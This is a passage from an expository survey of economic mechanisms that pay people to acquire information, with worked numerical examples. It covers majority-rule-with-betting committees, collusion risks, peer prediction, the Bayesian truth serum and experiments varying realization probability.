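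Suppose that one expert might have a private stake in seeing the contract rejected and would then always call it flawed. If the second expert thinks this is more likely than not, he also calls it flawed, without reading it, to collect the bonus. Even if the first expert is unbiased, he may suspect that the second believes him biased, and so call the contract flawed too. Pei and Strulovici construct a pattern of mutual suspicion in which this reasoning spreads until both experts always report "flawed", however small the original chance of bias.

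They stop suspicion from spreading by changing two rules. The executive signs only if both experts call the contract sound, so an expert who wants it signed cannot bring that about alone. She also pays more when they agree on "sound" than when they agree on "flawed". Suppose a review costs each expert $1,000 and the contract has a 40 percent chance of being sound. Bonuses of $1,700 each for agreeing that it is flawed and $6,800 each for agreeing that it is sound satisfy their conditions, and average $7,480 in total for the two experts. The larger bonus makes reading the contract worthwhile even for an expert who thinks his colleague is slightly more likely than not to be unreliable, so the suspicion stops spreading.

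Some experts may also be unable to judge the contract at any price. To handle this, Pei and Strulovici add a third message that lets an expert admit he is biased in favor of signing. It affects the decision in the same way as "sound" and earns a modest bonus unless the other expert reports "sound", so an expert who has read nothing prefers it to falsely claiming confidence. This version requires that the probability of the contract being sound not be exactly 50%. In the example, it also raises the average bill to at least $24,000.

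These guarantees hold only if biased or incompetent experts are rare. Pei and Strulovici prove that if such experts are common, no mechanism with finitely many messages works, even when the cost of reviewing is known to be low. They also study a stricter requirement, that the mechanism work for every expert whose beliefs are close to the expected ones, rather than in all but a few cases. If experts care only about money and reviewing has any positive cost, no mechanism meets this requirement.

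The executive also has two advantages over the purifier company. She knows the odds that the contract is sound and roughly what a review costs. She can compare the two experts' reports because both experts can discover the same fact. The company cannot use one buyer's report to confirm another's in the split market, since each buyer discovers a different fact.

### Learning that is not worth the effort

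Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. Bergemann and Välimäki (2002), in *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design*, aim for efficiency, meaning that people learn only when the total benefit to everyone exceeds the cost of learning, and the planner then makes the best use of what they learned. They show that the VCG mechanism always achieves both when values are private, that is, when each person's information is relevant only to their own value.

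This is compatible with Theorem 2. If a participant in the split market has to spend $250 worth of time to avoid a mistake that costs her at most $25, it is efficient for her to remain ignorant. An efficient mechanism therefore leaves her uninformed, and the company learns nothing about the spread. The same reasoning applies to the citizen who gained 80 cents from reading the waterworks measure under VCG when the others already knew their values. If her information concerns only herself, society as a whole also gains only 80 cents from her reading, so she is right not to spend an evening on it.

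Bergemann and Välimäki show that with common values, where one person's information matters to others, a mechanism cannot in general both use information efficiently and give people the right incentives to acquire it. They also give conditions under which every mechanism that uses information efficiently leads people to acquire too little of it, or too much. Two companies bidding for an oil field worth the same to either may both pay for a survey, although the survey only affects which of them profits. Citizens deciding on a shared waterworks are more likely to learn too little, since most of the benefit of reading the measure goes to others.

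## Theory: paying voters to predict the result

When a citizen studies the waterworks measure, most of the benefit goes to others, so a planner who wants informed votes has to reward studying in some other way. Camara and colleagues adapt their forecast payments to do this. The limits they found for market research matter less here, because choosing the policy with the higher total welfare requires knowing only the average value, not how values are spread around it.

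### How majority-rule-with-betting works

The planner draws a committee at random from the population to decide for everyone, instead of holding a full election. Random selection of this kind goes back to ancient Athens.

1. The planner announces the rules, including the scale λ of the forecast payments and a small probability δ.
2. Members have some time to study the measure. The planner does not check whether they do.
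3. Each member forecasts the share of the other members who will vote for the measure.
4. Each member votes for or against it.
5. With probability 1 − δ, the majority decides. With probability δ, the planner draws one member at random and her vote decides.
6. The planner scores each forecast against the other members' votes and pays λ times the score.

Voters are paid only for their forecasts. Nobody can buy a vote, and a poor forecaster's vote counts as much as a good one's. The planner wants to maximize the welfare of the whole population and ignores what the committee spends on learning. Camara and colleagues consider it reasonable to ignore this spending when the committee is much smaller than the population.

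### A measure that suits 70 or 40 percent

Suppose the waterworks measure would leave some citizens $200 better off and the rest $200 worse off. It would benefit either 70 percent of citizens or 40 percent, with equal probability, depending on how the new charges fall, which nobody has worked out. If a gain counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the average value of passing the measure is 0.4 per citizen in the first case and −0.2 in the second.

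A member who hasn't studied the measure has a 55 percent chance of gaining from it, so she votes for it. If nobody studies, the measure always passes, and average welfare is 0.1 a head, or $20. This is the ex-ante benchmark. If all members know their own values and the committee is large, the measure passes only when it benefits 70 percent of them, and average welfare is 0.2 a head, or $40. This is the ex-post benchmark.

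Each member can spend an hour, worth $10 to her, working out her future bills to learn whether she would gain. Majority rule alone gives her little reason to do so. Even if 100 other members had done it, their votes would tie only about 0.5 percent of the time, so knowing her own value would be worth about 41 cents.

Now suppose the planner pays each member a fixed amount minus λ times the squared error of her forecast, and each member expects all the others to learn their values. A member's own value is evidence about the others' values.

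| What she knows | Chance that the measure suits 70% | Best forecast of the vote share | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 55% | 0.0225 |
| She would gain | 64% | 59% | 0.0208 |
| She would lose | 33% | 50% | 0.0200 |

Learning her value lowers her expected squared error from 0.0225 to about 0.0205, a difference of 0.002. For that reduction to be worth $10, λ has to be about $4,900. A forecast that misses by 30 percentage points then costs her 0.3² × 4,900, or about $440. Scoring the members' full probability forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score would need a smaller λ, but the same $440 would be at stake.

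The stakes have to be so large because her own value is weak evidence of everyone else's. Many citizens lose from the measure even when most gain. With the meal kits, by contrast, one participant's value was enough to show whether the food was fresh.

At this scale, it is an equilibrium for everyone to learn. As with the meal kits, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to learn, because all members then vote for the measure and can easily forecast a vote share of 100 percent.

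Initial information can remove this bad equilibrium, as the free dinner did for the meal kits. Suppose a fifth of the members, a representative group, already know their values. If nobody else learns, the vote share is 94 percent when the measure suits 70 percent of citizens and 88 percent when it suits 40 percent. This 6-point difference gives the others only a weak reason to learn. They all learn in every equilibrium only if λ is above about $122,000, which is 25 times as high as before. At that level, a 30-point miss would cost $11,000.

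### Theorem 3 and its assumptions

Theorem 3 of Camara and colleagues guarantees the ex-ante benchmark in all equilibria and the ex-post benchmark in favorable ones, as their result for surveys does. Their proof uses majority-rule-with-betting and makes two strong assumptions. The first is that every citizen's value is 1 or −1, so nobody has more at stake than anyone else. The second is that each member can either learn her value exactly or learn nothing.

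The assumption about values is there because majority rule gives every vote the same weight, however much the voter has at stake. When everyone has the same amount at stake, the average value is positive exactly when more than half the population gains, so an informed majority is right. The assumption about learning rules out votes in which some members have strong evidence and others have weak evidence. Suppose each of 100 members stands to gain or lose 1 from a measure. If 40 are certain it would hurt them and the other 60 think it 51 percent likely to help them, it passes by 60 votes to 40, although the members' expected values add up to −38.8.

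Camara and colleagues consider two cases for the favorable equilibrium. If the share of citizens who gain varies with the state, a member's own value helps to predict the vote share, so with a large enough λ it is an equilibrium for everyone to learn. If the share is the same in every state, learning doesn't help anyone forecast, so it is an equilibrium for nobody to learn. The planner loses nothing in that case, because the option that looked better at the start is the better one.

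The guarantee for all equilibria follows from counting votes. In any equilibrium, some members know their values and vote for the option that is better for them, and the rest vote for the option that looked better at the start. In the waterworks example, the uninformed members all vote for the measure, so the informed members can defeat it only if more than half of them would lose from it. In a large committee, this happens only when most of the population would lose too, so a committee that rejects the initial favorite is right to do so.

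This argument takes for granted that uninformed members vote for the option they think better, which majority rule alone does not ensure.

### Why the payments make voting honest

Suppose 100 members of a committee of 101 have learned whether a measure would benefit them and vote accordingly, while the last member has not. She thinks the measure is equally likely to benefit 40 percent or 70 percent of citizens, so she has a 55 percent chance of benefiting. Her vote matters only if the others split 50–50, which is about 800 times as likely if the measure benefits 40 percent of citizens as if it benefits 70 percent. When her vote matters, she therefore has only about a 40 percent chance of benefiting, so she should vote against the measure even though she expects to benefit from it.

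In general, an honest voter supports the measure if

E[*v* | what she knows] ≥ 0,

where E stands for the expected value. A voter who reasons as if her vote were pivotal supports it if

E[*v* | what she knows, and the others are tied] ≥ 0.

The two conditions can differ only if a tie would give her new information about *v*. Camara and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen in equilibrium when forecast payments are large. If her value is related to the vote share, learning it would improve her forecast, so she learns it, and a tie among the others then can't change her mind. If her value is unrelated to the vote share, a tie gives her no information about it. She votes honestly in both cases.

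The forecast payments therefore address all three weaknesses of majority rule. A member earns them whether or not her vote changes the result, and the planner can set them high enough to compensate her for the benefit that her learning brings to others. They also remove her reason to vote against her own judgment, as long as members do not agree on their votes in advance.

*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) proposes a mechanism that collects and combines the private evidence voters already hold about a hidden state. Schoenebeck and Tao point out that even voters who all want the same thing can choose the wrong option if they vote on their evidence, because it may be biased in the same direction for everyone. Their mechanism does not require voters to be able to learn their own values. But Camara and colleagues could not use it to prove their theorem, because it relies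 on particular assumptions about the evidence and has several equilibria.

### Why one random member sometimes decides

If the majority always decided, all members could vote against the waterworks measure in equilibrium. No single vote would change the result, and everyone could predict that the measure would get no votes without learning anything about it. The city would then reject a measure that everyone expects to be worth $20 a head, falling short of the ex-ante benchmark.

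The small probability δ rules this out. Each member now has a chance of at least δ/*n* of deciding the outcome, where *n* is the size of the committee, so voting against her own judgment always costs her something on average, though the amount can be tiny. With δ at 1 percent and 101 members, an uninformed member who votes against the measure loses an average of a fifth of a cent.

Laslier and Weibull (2013), in *An Incentive‐Compatible Condorcet Jury Theorem*, use nearly the same voting rule without payments. Their committee members already have private evidence and agree on what to do in each state, though they may disagree about how bad each mistake would be. An earlier version, *Commitee decisions* (2006), explains why a random vote encourages honesty. If a single randomly drawn vote always decided, a member's vote would matter only if the planner drew it, so she would do best to vote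 honestly whatever the others did. But this rule uses only one member's evidence. In the waterworks example, letting a randomly drawn informed member decide would give an average welfare of 0.1 a head, no more than the planner could achieve without asking anyone.

Laslier and Weibull therefore let the majority decide most of the time and occasionally let one randomly drawn vote decide. They prove that honest voting is then the only equilibrium, and that the chance of using a single vote can shrink toward zero as the committee grows.

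A random vote works so well in their model because ties become extremely rare in large committees. The same can happen with the waterworks measure. With no forecast payment, the uninformed member among informed ones votes honestly only if δ is above one-half in a committee of 101, while a δ below one in ten million is enough in a committee of 1,001. But if the measure suited 49 percent of citizens in that state instead of 40, ties would be common, and even a committee of 1,001 would need δ above one-half. A planner who doesn't know how evenly opinion may split cannot rely on the random vote alone.

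### Why the payments must outgrow the random vote

The planner wants δ to be small, since a single member often gets the decision wrong. But as δ shrinks, a member's vote may become pivotal only in rare circumstances, and those circumstances may be highly informative about her value. Paying her to forecast the result gives her little incentive to learn about such rare events.

Suppose the measure is equally likely to help or hurt a member. Her vote has a 2 in 10,000 chance of being pivotal if the measure would hurt her, and no chance if it would help her. So if her vote is pivotal, the measure is bad for her. To reward her for learning this in advance, the scoring rule in Camara and colleagues' proof includes a separate quadratic score for forecasting whether her vote will be pivotal. But learning whether the measure would help or hurt her changes that forecast only from 1 in 10,000 to either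 2 in 10,000 or zero, which raises her expected score by 0.00000002. For that gain to be worth $10, λ would have to be $500 million.

The general bound has the same structure. Let *c̄* be the most it could cost a member to learn her value on top of whatever else she learns, *v*_H and *v*_L the highest and lowest possible values, and *k* the number of possible values. The chance that reasoning as if she were pivotal changes a member's expected value by *t* or more is at most

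(1/*t*) × √[ *k* (*v*_H − *v*_L) *c̄* / ((δ/*n*)² λ) ].

Halving δ doubles this limit, and λ has to be four times as large to bring it back down. For the guarantee to cover all *n* members at once, λ must grow faster than *n*⁴/δ². In the general version of their proof, Camara and colleagues let δ be 1/√*n* and λ be *n*⁷. For a committee of 100, this gives a 10 percent chance of a random decision and a scale of 100 trillion. As with the survey result, these rates have to cover every population the model allows, and a planner can't use them to find the scale his own committee needs.

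### The general version buys votes

Theorem 3 also holds without the two strong assumptions, but the mechanism then uses VCG payments instead of majority rule. Each member predicts the average value the others will report, then reports her own value. The VCG rules determine the outcome and the payments.

For example, suppose three members value a measure at $100, −$40 and −$40. Majority rule rejects it. Under VCG it passes because the values add up to $20. The member who gains $100 pays $80, the others' combined loss, because they would have rejected the measure without her.

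This mechanism also needs randomness, and the planner adds a random amount to the total so that members can't draw sharp conclusions from being pivotal. With probability δ, he instead picks one member and a price at random. If she reported at least that price, she pays it and the measure passes for everyone.

Camara and colleagues acknowledge that buying votes cannot be used in many settings, so they developed the simpler version. A planner who wants to avoid buying votes can rely on their proof only if citizens have roughly equal stakes and tend to learn either everything that matters to them or nothing. Neither condition is likely to hold for a real waterworks measure, which may cost one household $50 a year and a laundry thousands.

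### What a committee would cost

As in the meal-kit survey, most of the money would go to the fixed amount that keeps members from owing anything. To cover every possible forecast, the planner would have to set it at $4,900 per member, and a committee of 101 could cost nearly $500,000. If he knew that the vote share would be roughly 40 to 70 percent, he could set the fixed amount at $440, and the committee would cost at most about $44,000. An honest forecaster would then almost never owe anything. In a city of 10,000, an informed decision is worth about $200,000 more than an uninformed one, so only the cheaper committee would be worth its cost.

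A smaller committee would save money but make more mistakes. The scale λ needed to make everyone learn is the same for any committee size, since the others' votes depend on the state in the same way. With 101 informed members, the committee passes a harmful measure about 2 percent of the time and almost never rejects a good one. With 11 members, it passes a harmful measure 25 percent of the time and rejects a good one 8 percent of the time. These extra mistakes lower average welfare by about $8 a person. In a city of 10,000, the total loss is about $77,000, more than the $40,000 saved in payments. In a town of 1,000, the loss would be $7,700, less than the savings, so the smaller committee would be the better choice.

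Other economists, including Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada in *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022), have studied how to pay committee members for learning. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (2026) reports that work on committee design that includes such payments tends to find conditions that favor small committees. Camara and colleagues allow the committee to be small compared with the population, but their guarantees hold only as the committee grows without limit.

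Camara and colleagues also point out that a committee replaces a full election, so the planner could put the savings toward the forecast payments. If an election costs $5 per voter, a city of 10,000 voters would save $50,000 by using a committee instead, enough to pay for the cheaper committee. The saving would be much smaller if the measure shared a ballot with contests that the city has to hold anyway. Voters who stay home also save time, but that doesn't help the planner's budget.

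### Why members do not bet against each other

The planner could avoid most of these costs by asking members to bet against one another, so that the losers pay the winners. Camara and colleagues expect this to fail because of a no-trade theorem. People who start with the same beliefs and care only about money should not want to bet with each other just because they have learned different things.

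Suppose Ann and Bella, two members of the waterworks committee, have each worked out their bills. Ann would gain from the measure, so she thinks it 64 percent likely to suit 70 percent of citizens. Bella would lose and puts the chance at 33 percent. Both would expect to profit from an even bet on whether the measure suits 70 percent of citizens. But Ann can infer from Bella's willingness to bet that Bella would lose from the measure, so she lowers her estimate to 47 percent and no longer wants the bet. Other odds don't help, because once both have made such inferences, any odds that attract one will put off the other.

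The effort of learning makes betting even less attractive. The members' wins and losses add up to zero, so if each member spends $10 worth of time learning in order to bet, they lose $10 each on average. At least one of them would have done better by neither learning nor betting. In equilibrium nobody bets, and the payments give no one a reason to learn.

People do bet on elections, so real bettors must differ from those in the theorem. Some may enjoy betting, and others may be overconfident in their judgment. Camara and colleagues note that their mechanism may look similar to the political betting markets already available to voters in many democracies. But in their mechanism, the planner takes the other side of every bet and expects to lose money, so each member can expect to profit from learning, even if all the others learn as much as she does.

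## Theory: how payments for learning can be manipulated

A planner who pays generously for accurate forecasts gives participants a reason to study, but also a reason to make the result easy to predict. Only a group can do the latter, and the large payments that get individuals to study may also increase what a group gains by agreeing not to study.

### What keeps a lone participant honest

Under BDM-with-betting, the value a participant reports doesn't affect her own forecast payment, and her forecast affects neither her purchase nor the planner's estimate. Misreporting her value by *d* still costs her an average of *d*²/(2*R*) on the purchase, or *d*²/200 when the price range *R* is $100 wide.

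These losses are small, and a participant who cares about how the planner uses the estimate may accept them, a motive the model leaves out. Suppose the meal-kit company will set its monthly price at the average value it estimates, and a shopper expects to subscribe for a year. In a sample of 1,000, understating her value by *d* lowers the monthly price by *d*/1,000 and saves her 12*d*/1,000 over the year. Given the loss of *d*²/200, she does best to understate by $1.20, which hardly matters. But if 40 friends who value the kits highly agree to act together, they do best if each understates by $48. The monthly price then falls by $1.92, which saves each of them $23 over the year, while each loses $11.52 on the purchase.

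A low realization probability makes this problem much worse. If the company carries out only one purchase in 30, the expected loss from lying is a thirtieth as large, and a shopper acting alone does best to understate by $36.

### What a group gains by staying ignorant

Camara and colleagues consider only what one participant could gain by changing her behavior, so applying their model to groups goes beyond what they prove, but the arithmetic is simple. In the meal-kit example, where values depend on both freshness and personal taste, cooking takes $50 worth of a participant's time. With λ = 5 and a large sample, her average earnings are as follows.

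| | Everyone cooks | Nobody cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast payment | $500.00 | $500.00 |
| Gain from the purchase | $15.00 | $12.50 |
| Cost of cooking | −$50.00 | $0 |
| Total | $465.00 | $512.50 |

Every participant is $47.50 better off if nobody learns, although the company's loss is then 500 instead of 100. Raising λ doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to both columns. Nobody has to enforce an agreement to stay ignorant, because once a message in a group chat has convinced participants that the others won't cook, none of them gains by cooking.

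The free dinner, which ruled out the uninformed equilibrium when λ was 12, makes such an agreement harder to keep. The group could still agree that all will report $50 and nobody will cook. This would save each member $37.50 worth of time on average and cost her $2.50 on the purchase. The agreement isn't an equilibrium, because a member who disliked the dinner knows that the kits are worth only $20 to her and gains $4.50 by secretly reporting $20. But friends may keep their promise even when they could gain $4.50 by breaking it.

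A larger λ helps the planner if a tenth of the members break the agreement by reporting honestly after the dinner. The average report then depends slightly on freshness again. With λ = 12, the difference is too small to make the others cook, but with λ = 120 it is large enough.

### Agreements among voters

In the waterworks vote, larger payments make it more attractive for nobody to study the measure. Even if all committee members study it, each still forecasts the vote share poorly. At the λ of $4,900 needed to make studying worthwhile, these errors cost her about $100 on average, and studying costs her another $10. If nobody studies, all vote for the measure and forecast the result perfectly. Each member then loses $20 on average as a citizen because the decision is less informed, but she is still about $90 better off than if everyone had studied.

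The planner could try to rule out ignorance by ensuring that a fifth of the members know their values, but λ must then exceed $122,000. At that scale, forecasting errors cost the average informed member about $2,500. Members can all avoid this penalty by agreeing to vote the same way. The only deterrent is the small chance δ that one randomly drawn vote decides the outcome. With δ at 1 percent and 101 members, a member who knows that the measure would cost her $200 loses 2 cents on average by voting for it. Even if a randomly drawn vote always decided, she would lose only $2 on average.

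A secret ballot makes the agreement harder to enforce because nobody can see who broke it, but members can still tell from their own forecast payments whether somebody has broken it.

The agreement works equally well whichever way the members vote, so an outsider can choose which way they vote. A contractor who would lose business under the measure could write to all members and suggest that they vote no. If they do, a city of 10,000 misses out on a measure worth an average of $200,000 to its citizens, and the planner does worse than if he had consulted nobody.

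### Sharing findings and spreading rumors

Contact between participants can also help the planner. Suppose one meal-kit participant cooks and tells the others whether the food is fresh. They all report $70 if it is and $30 if it isn't, and they forecast the average correctly. The company gets the right estimate, and only one person has to cook.

But she may lie. If she says the food is stale when it is fresh, and the others believe her, they all report $30 and forecast $30. They collect the full forecast payment, lose an average of $8 on purchases, and leave the company's estimate $40 too low. Nobody has a reason to check the rumor, because people are paid for knowing what the others will report, and the others will report what the rumor implies.

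Theorem 1 does not cover this case, because participants in the model correctly judge how reliable their information is. If they know that such a rumor is right 80 percent of the time, they report $62 or $38, and the company's loss is 356. That is below the 500 with no information but still far above 100, and nobody has a reason to cook, which would reduce the loss further.

### Peer prediction

Designers of review systems met similar problems when they tried to pay people for opinions that nobody can check. The simplest approach is to pay people for agreeing with one another, but this discourages them from reporting unusual opinions. Suppose a new blender model is equally likely to be good or poor, and 85 percent of buyers have a good experience with a good model and 45 percent with a poor one. A buyer whose blender disappoints her still thinks that another buyer has a 54 percent chance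 of a good experience. If the planner pays her for agreeing with that buyer, she will report a good experience.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the source of these probabilities, proposes a different payment. The planner uses each buyer's report to forecast another buyer's report, and pays the first buyer according to the forecast's accuracy. The forecast chance that the other report is good is 54 percent after a bad report and 71 percent after a good one. Under the quadratic rule with a top payment of $100, the disappointed buyer expects $75.13 if she is honest and $72.04 if she lies, so honesty is an equilibrium.

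In another equilibrium, all buyers say their blenders were good, whether or not they were. Each then earns $91.68, compared with an average of $77.95 when all are honest. Everyone saying "bad" is also an equilibrium, but it pays less.

The planner can multiply the payments to reward learning as well as honesty. A reviewer who hasn't used the blender does best to call it good, and she expects $76.87 if the others are informed and honest. Using it first would raise that by only $1.08. To make up for $10 worth of effort, the planner has to multiply the payments by more than nine. But this also raises the advantage of everyone saying "good" from about $14 to about $127, before counting the effort they save. The planner must also know how likely each kind of experience is, which he usually doesn't for a new product.

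Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove the reward for giving the same answer every time. Their scheme is for workers who judge many items, such as whether photographs are suitable for children. For each item, the planner pays a worker for agreeing with another worker and deducts an amount based on how often the two would agree by chance, given how often each says yes on other items. If both always say yes, they would agree every time by chance alone, so they earn nothing. Suppose half the photographs are suitable and careful workers are right 90 percent of the time. Two careful workers agree on 82 percent of the photographs, compared with 50 percent by chance, so each earns an average of 32 cents for every dollar at stake.

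Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more, so their scheme rewards effort directly. If there is any chance, however small, that a trusted person also judges each item, careful work is essentially the only equilibrium. But they assume that workers don't know whom the planner will compare them with, and so cannot collude. The scheme also needs many items with right answers, whereas a shopper can dislike meal kits that everyone else enjoys without being mistaken.

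### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, is meant for questions of opinion that have no right answer. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. The planner then scores each answer by the formula

log(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. If 30 percent of respondents say that they would subscribe to the meal kits and the average prediction was 20 percent, everyone who said yes scores log(30/20), or about 0.41. The planner also scores the predictions themselves for accuracy.

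Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain why this rewards honesty. People treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's, so a person who would subscribe expects yes, her true answer, to be more common than the average prediction. A person who wouldn't subscribe expects the same of no. Unlike the method of Miller and colleagues, this one doesn't require the planner to know any probabilities, but it does require a large sample. It also assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs and update them correctly, which Weaver and Prelec doubt is true of real surveys.

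Weaver and Prelec also acknowledge other equilibria. For example, if all respondents toss a coin to choose an answer and predict an even split, each answer is exactly as common as predicted and scores zero. They describe the scoring as a zero-sum contest, so the average respondent earns nothing from it in the honest equilibrium either. If forming an opinion takes effort, respondents as a group are therefore better off tossing coins.

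According to Camara and colleagues, the truth serum encourages truthful reporting but not necessarily learning. A shopper who has never seen the meal kits can answer truthfully by giving her first impression. Paying people by their scores may still make them think harder about what they already know. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people said which names and terms they recognized from a list that included invented ones. Those paid by their scores took 7 minutes and 23 seconds on average, compared with 6 minutes and 28 seconds for the others. But recognizing a name is much easier than finding out what a new product is worth.

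### A free cue that everyone can see

Even when a scheme pays nothing for blind agreement, participants can coordinate on something easy to see. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes time, but students can see its length and formatting at a glance.

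Suppose half the essays are long, length has nothing to do with quality, and all graders call only the long ones good. Two graders then agree on every essay, when they would agree on half by chance, so each earns 50 cents for every dollar at stake under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule. Careful graders who are right 90 percent of the time earn only 32 cents, even though they have to read the essays. Dasgupta and Ghosh's result doesn't cover this case because they assume that workers who make no effort can only guess independently.

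Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every scheme that bases payments only on participants' reports and doesn't rely on knowing how their information is distributed. The planner sees only the reports, so he cannot tell whether they come from reading or from a free cue. Suppose participants could honestly report either of two kinds of information under the scheme, and the first pays at least as well as the second. It is possible that the first is the free cue and the second is what the planner wants, in which case all participants prefer to report the cue. They may not always do so in practice. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported truthfully under such schemes and one, from 2014, in which participants colluded on uninformative answers.

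Gao and colleagues recommend having a trusted grader check some of the essays. Suppose careful reading takes $2 worth of a student's time and earns her $10 more than relying on length if a teacher checks the essay. If the planner pays a flat amount for unchecked essays, she reads carefully as long as the teacher checks at least 20 percent of all essays. Suppose instead that the planner pays for agreement on unchecked essays, and that relying on length earns her $5 more on each of these when the other graders also rely on length. The teacher then has to check 47 percent of all essays to get her to read carefully. Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the schemes of this kind they know of, adding payments for agreement never reduces the number of checks needed to make careful work the best-paid equilibrium.

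### What a real purchase adds

A company cannot check what a meal kit is worth to a shopper, but it can sell her one based on the value she reports. If it paid participants only for agreement, they could coordinate on the weather the day the survey opened, all answering "good" after rain and "bad" after sunshine. Under BDM-with-betting, a shopper who misreported her value because of the rain would lose money on the purchase without improving her forecast payment. A shared cue can therefore influence reports in equilibrium only as far as it is informative about the product. Participants may still rely on such a cue instead of cooking, as they did with the rumor, but it cannot make the estimate worse than the ex-ante benchmark in a large sample with large payments.

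Camara and colleagues point out that existing impossibility results would apply to a planner who could only make payments and had nothing to sell or decide. In their voting mechanism, the randomly drawn vote plays the same role as the purchase, but its effect is much weaker. A member of the waterworks committee loses at most 2 cents by ignoring her own interests.

The company can also make sure that some participants learn by paying a random tenth of them to cook with the kits under supervision. Even if nobody else cooks, the average report then differs by $4 depending on freshness. With λ = 50, a participant who hasn't cooked expects to lose $50 in forecast payments, so she cooks too. With λ = 500, she expects to lose $500, and the whole group is better off learning than staying ignorant. For a sample of 1,000, 100 supervised trials at $50 each would cost $5,000, which is little compared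 with the forecast payments.

The same approach doesn't align the group's interests with the planner's in the waterworks vote. If a fifth of the members know their values and nobody else studies, forecasting errors at a λ of $122,000 cost each of the others about $110, compared with about $2,500 if everyone studies.

### Voting after a poll

Other designs avoid payments and try to make better use of what voters already know. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* builds on a method related to the truth serum, which favors whichever option is more popular than voters predicted. In *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues consider that design too complicated for people to trust and suggest a nonbinding poll before the vote.

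Suppose 100 engineers must decide whether to replace a reservoir liner that is equally likely to be leaking or sound. Each runs a test that a leaking liner fails 90% of the time and a sound liner fails 60% of the time. Most tests fail either way, so if the engineers vote according to their tests, they will almost always replace the liner, even if it is sound. If they first hold a poll in which they vote according to their tests, about 90 will favor replacement if the liner is leaking and about 60 if it is sound. After seeing the count, they can all vote for the right option. An engineer who applies probability theory would switch to replacement at about 77 votes, while one who checks whether the count is higher than she expected would switch at 75. Han and colleagues show that in a large electorate any threshold safely between the two expected counts works, and that voters need not use the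 same one.

Han and colleagues use a definition of equilibrium in which no group can gain more than a negligible amount by acting together. They prove that in large electorates every such equilibrium almost surely leads to the option that a majority would choose if it knew the facts. Collusion does no harm here because voters whose preference depends on the facts want the right decision, and nobody pays them for a predictable result.

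Voters who always prefer the same option may still try to sway the poll. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, 5 of 20 voters always favor a policy, 6 always oppose it, and the other 9 want it only if a risk is high. If the committed voters stick to their positions in the poll, the 9 should support the policy when it gets at least 11 votes. They can work out this threshold only if they know how many voters are committed to each side. If there were 7 supporters instead of 5, the policy would get about 12 votes even when the risk was low, and the 9 would wrongly support it.

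The poll also doesn't encourage uninformed voters to learn. In the model, voters receive information for free. If each engineer had to pay for her test, she would have little reason to run it, because a single vote would almost never move the poll count across the threshold.

### The cost of learning about other people

Forecast payments also encourage participants to learn about one another. Camara and colleagues cite Pernoud and Gleyze's (2024) work on auctions as an example of how incentives to learn about others can reduce efficiency. A bidder may put effort into guessing her rivals' bids instead of examining the item. School applicants have a similar reason to study their competitors when their chances depend on who else applies.

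This distortion is small in the meal-kit survey. A participant who buys the laboratory test instead of cooking loses about 50 cents on the purchase because she doesn't know her own taste.

The zoom-lens example is less benign. At λ = 588, participants in a sample of 1,000 spend about $81,000 on technicians but improve their purchases by only about $7,500 in total. The company covers the difference through its forecast payments and gets a more accurate estimate in return.

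## Experiments with buyers

Marketing researchers and economists have not yet tried forecast payments on buyers, but they have tested the underlying idea that people work harder to learn what something is worth to them when more depends on their answer. Camara and colleagues cite three of these tests as evidence that companies have trouble finding out what people would pay for unfamiliar products. Two vary the realization probability, and the third varies the prices in the BDM mechanism.

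### A new product in a mobile game

Cao and Zhang (2020), in *Preference Learning and Demand Forecast*, asked whether a company can carry out only some purchases and still forecast what people would do if every purchase were certain to go through. They ran their experiment in a mobile soccer game that was offering a new "lucky player package", which gives the buyer one of six soccer players at random. Users pay for it in diamonds, a currency they buy with real money.

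Cao and Zhang's *Online Appendix for Preference Learning and Demand Forecast* (2020) describes an experiment that assigned a game's incoming users in rotation to 20 conditions, which combined four realization probabilities (0, 1/30, 1/2 and 1) with five prices (1,600 to 3,200 diamonds, in steps of 400). Each condition had 271 users. Users at 1/30 or 1/2 read that if they chose to buy, a lottery would decide whether they received the package and paid for it. Users at 0 read that their choice was hypothetical. Before choosing, users could tap an icon to see the six players, then tap each player to read about his skills, so learning about this product took a few minutes at most.

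Cao and Zhang assume that a user chooses how much effort *t* to put into learning, and that *t* is also the probability that she succeeds. Her best choice is

*t*\* = min{ (*r*/*c*) × (E[(*v* − *p*)⁺] − (*μ* − *p*)⁺), 1 },

where *r* is the realization probability, *c* is her cost of effort, *v* is her value, *p* is the price and *μ* is her initial guess at her value. The sign ⁺ means that a negative amount counts as zero. The first term in the large brackets is what she expects to gain if she learns her value before deciding, because she then buys only when the package is worth more than its price. The second term is what she expects to gain if she decides on her guess. The difference is the reward for learning at that price. She multiplies it by *r* because her choice may not count, and divides it by *c* because effort is unpleasant. This is the effort she would choose if reaching a probability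 *t* cost her *ct*²/2.

Suppose a user thinks that the package is equally likely to be worth 1,200 or 3,600 diamonds to her, so her guess is 2,400, and her cost *c* is 500. At a price of 2,400, she expects to gain 0.5 × 1,200 = 600 if she learns her value, and nothing if she goes by her guess. When the purchase is certain, the formula gives 600/500, which is above 1, so she learns her value for sure. At a price of 3,200, she would refuse the package unless she learned that it was worth 3,600 to her, so the reward for learning is only 0.5 × 400 = 200.

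| Realization probability | Chance that she learns at a price of 2,400 | Chance that she learns at a price of 3,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1/30 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 1/2 | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 40% |

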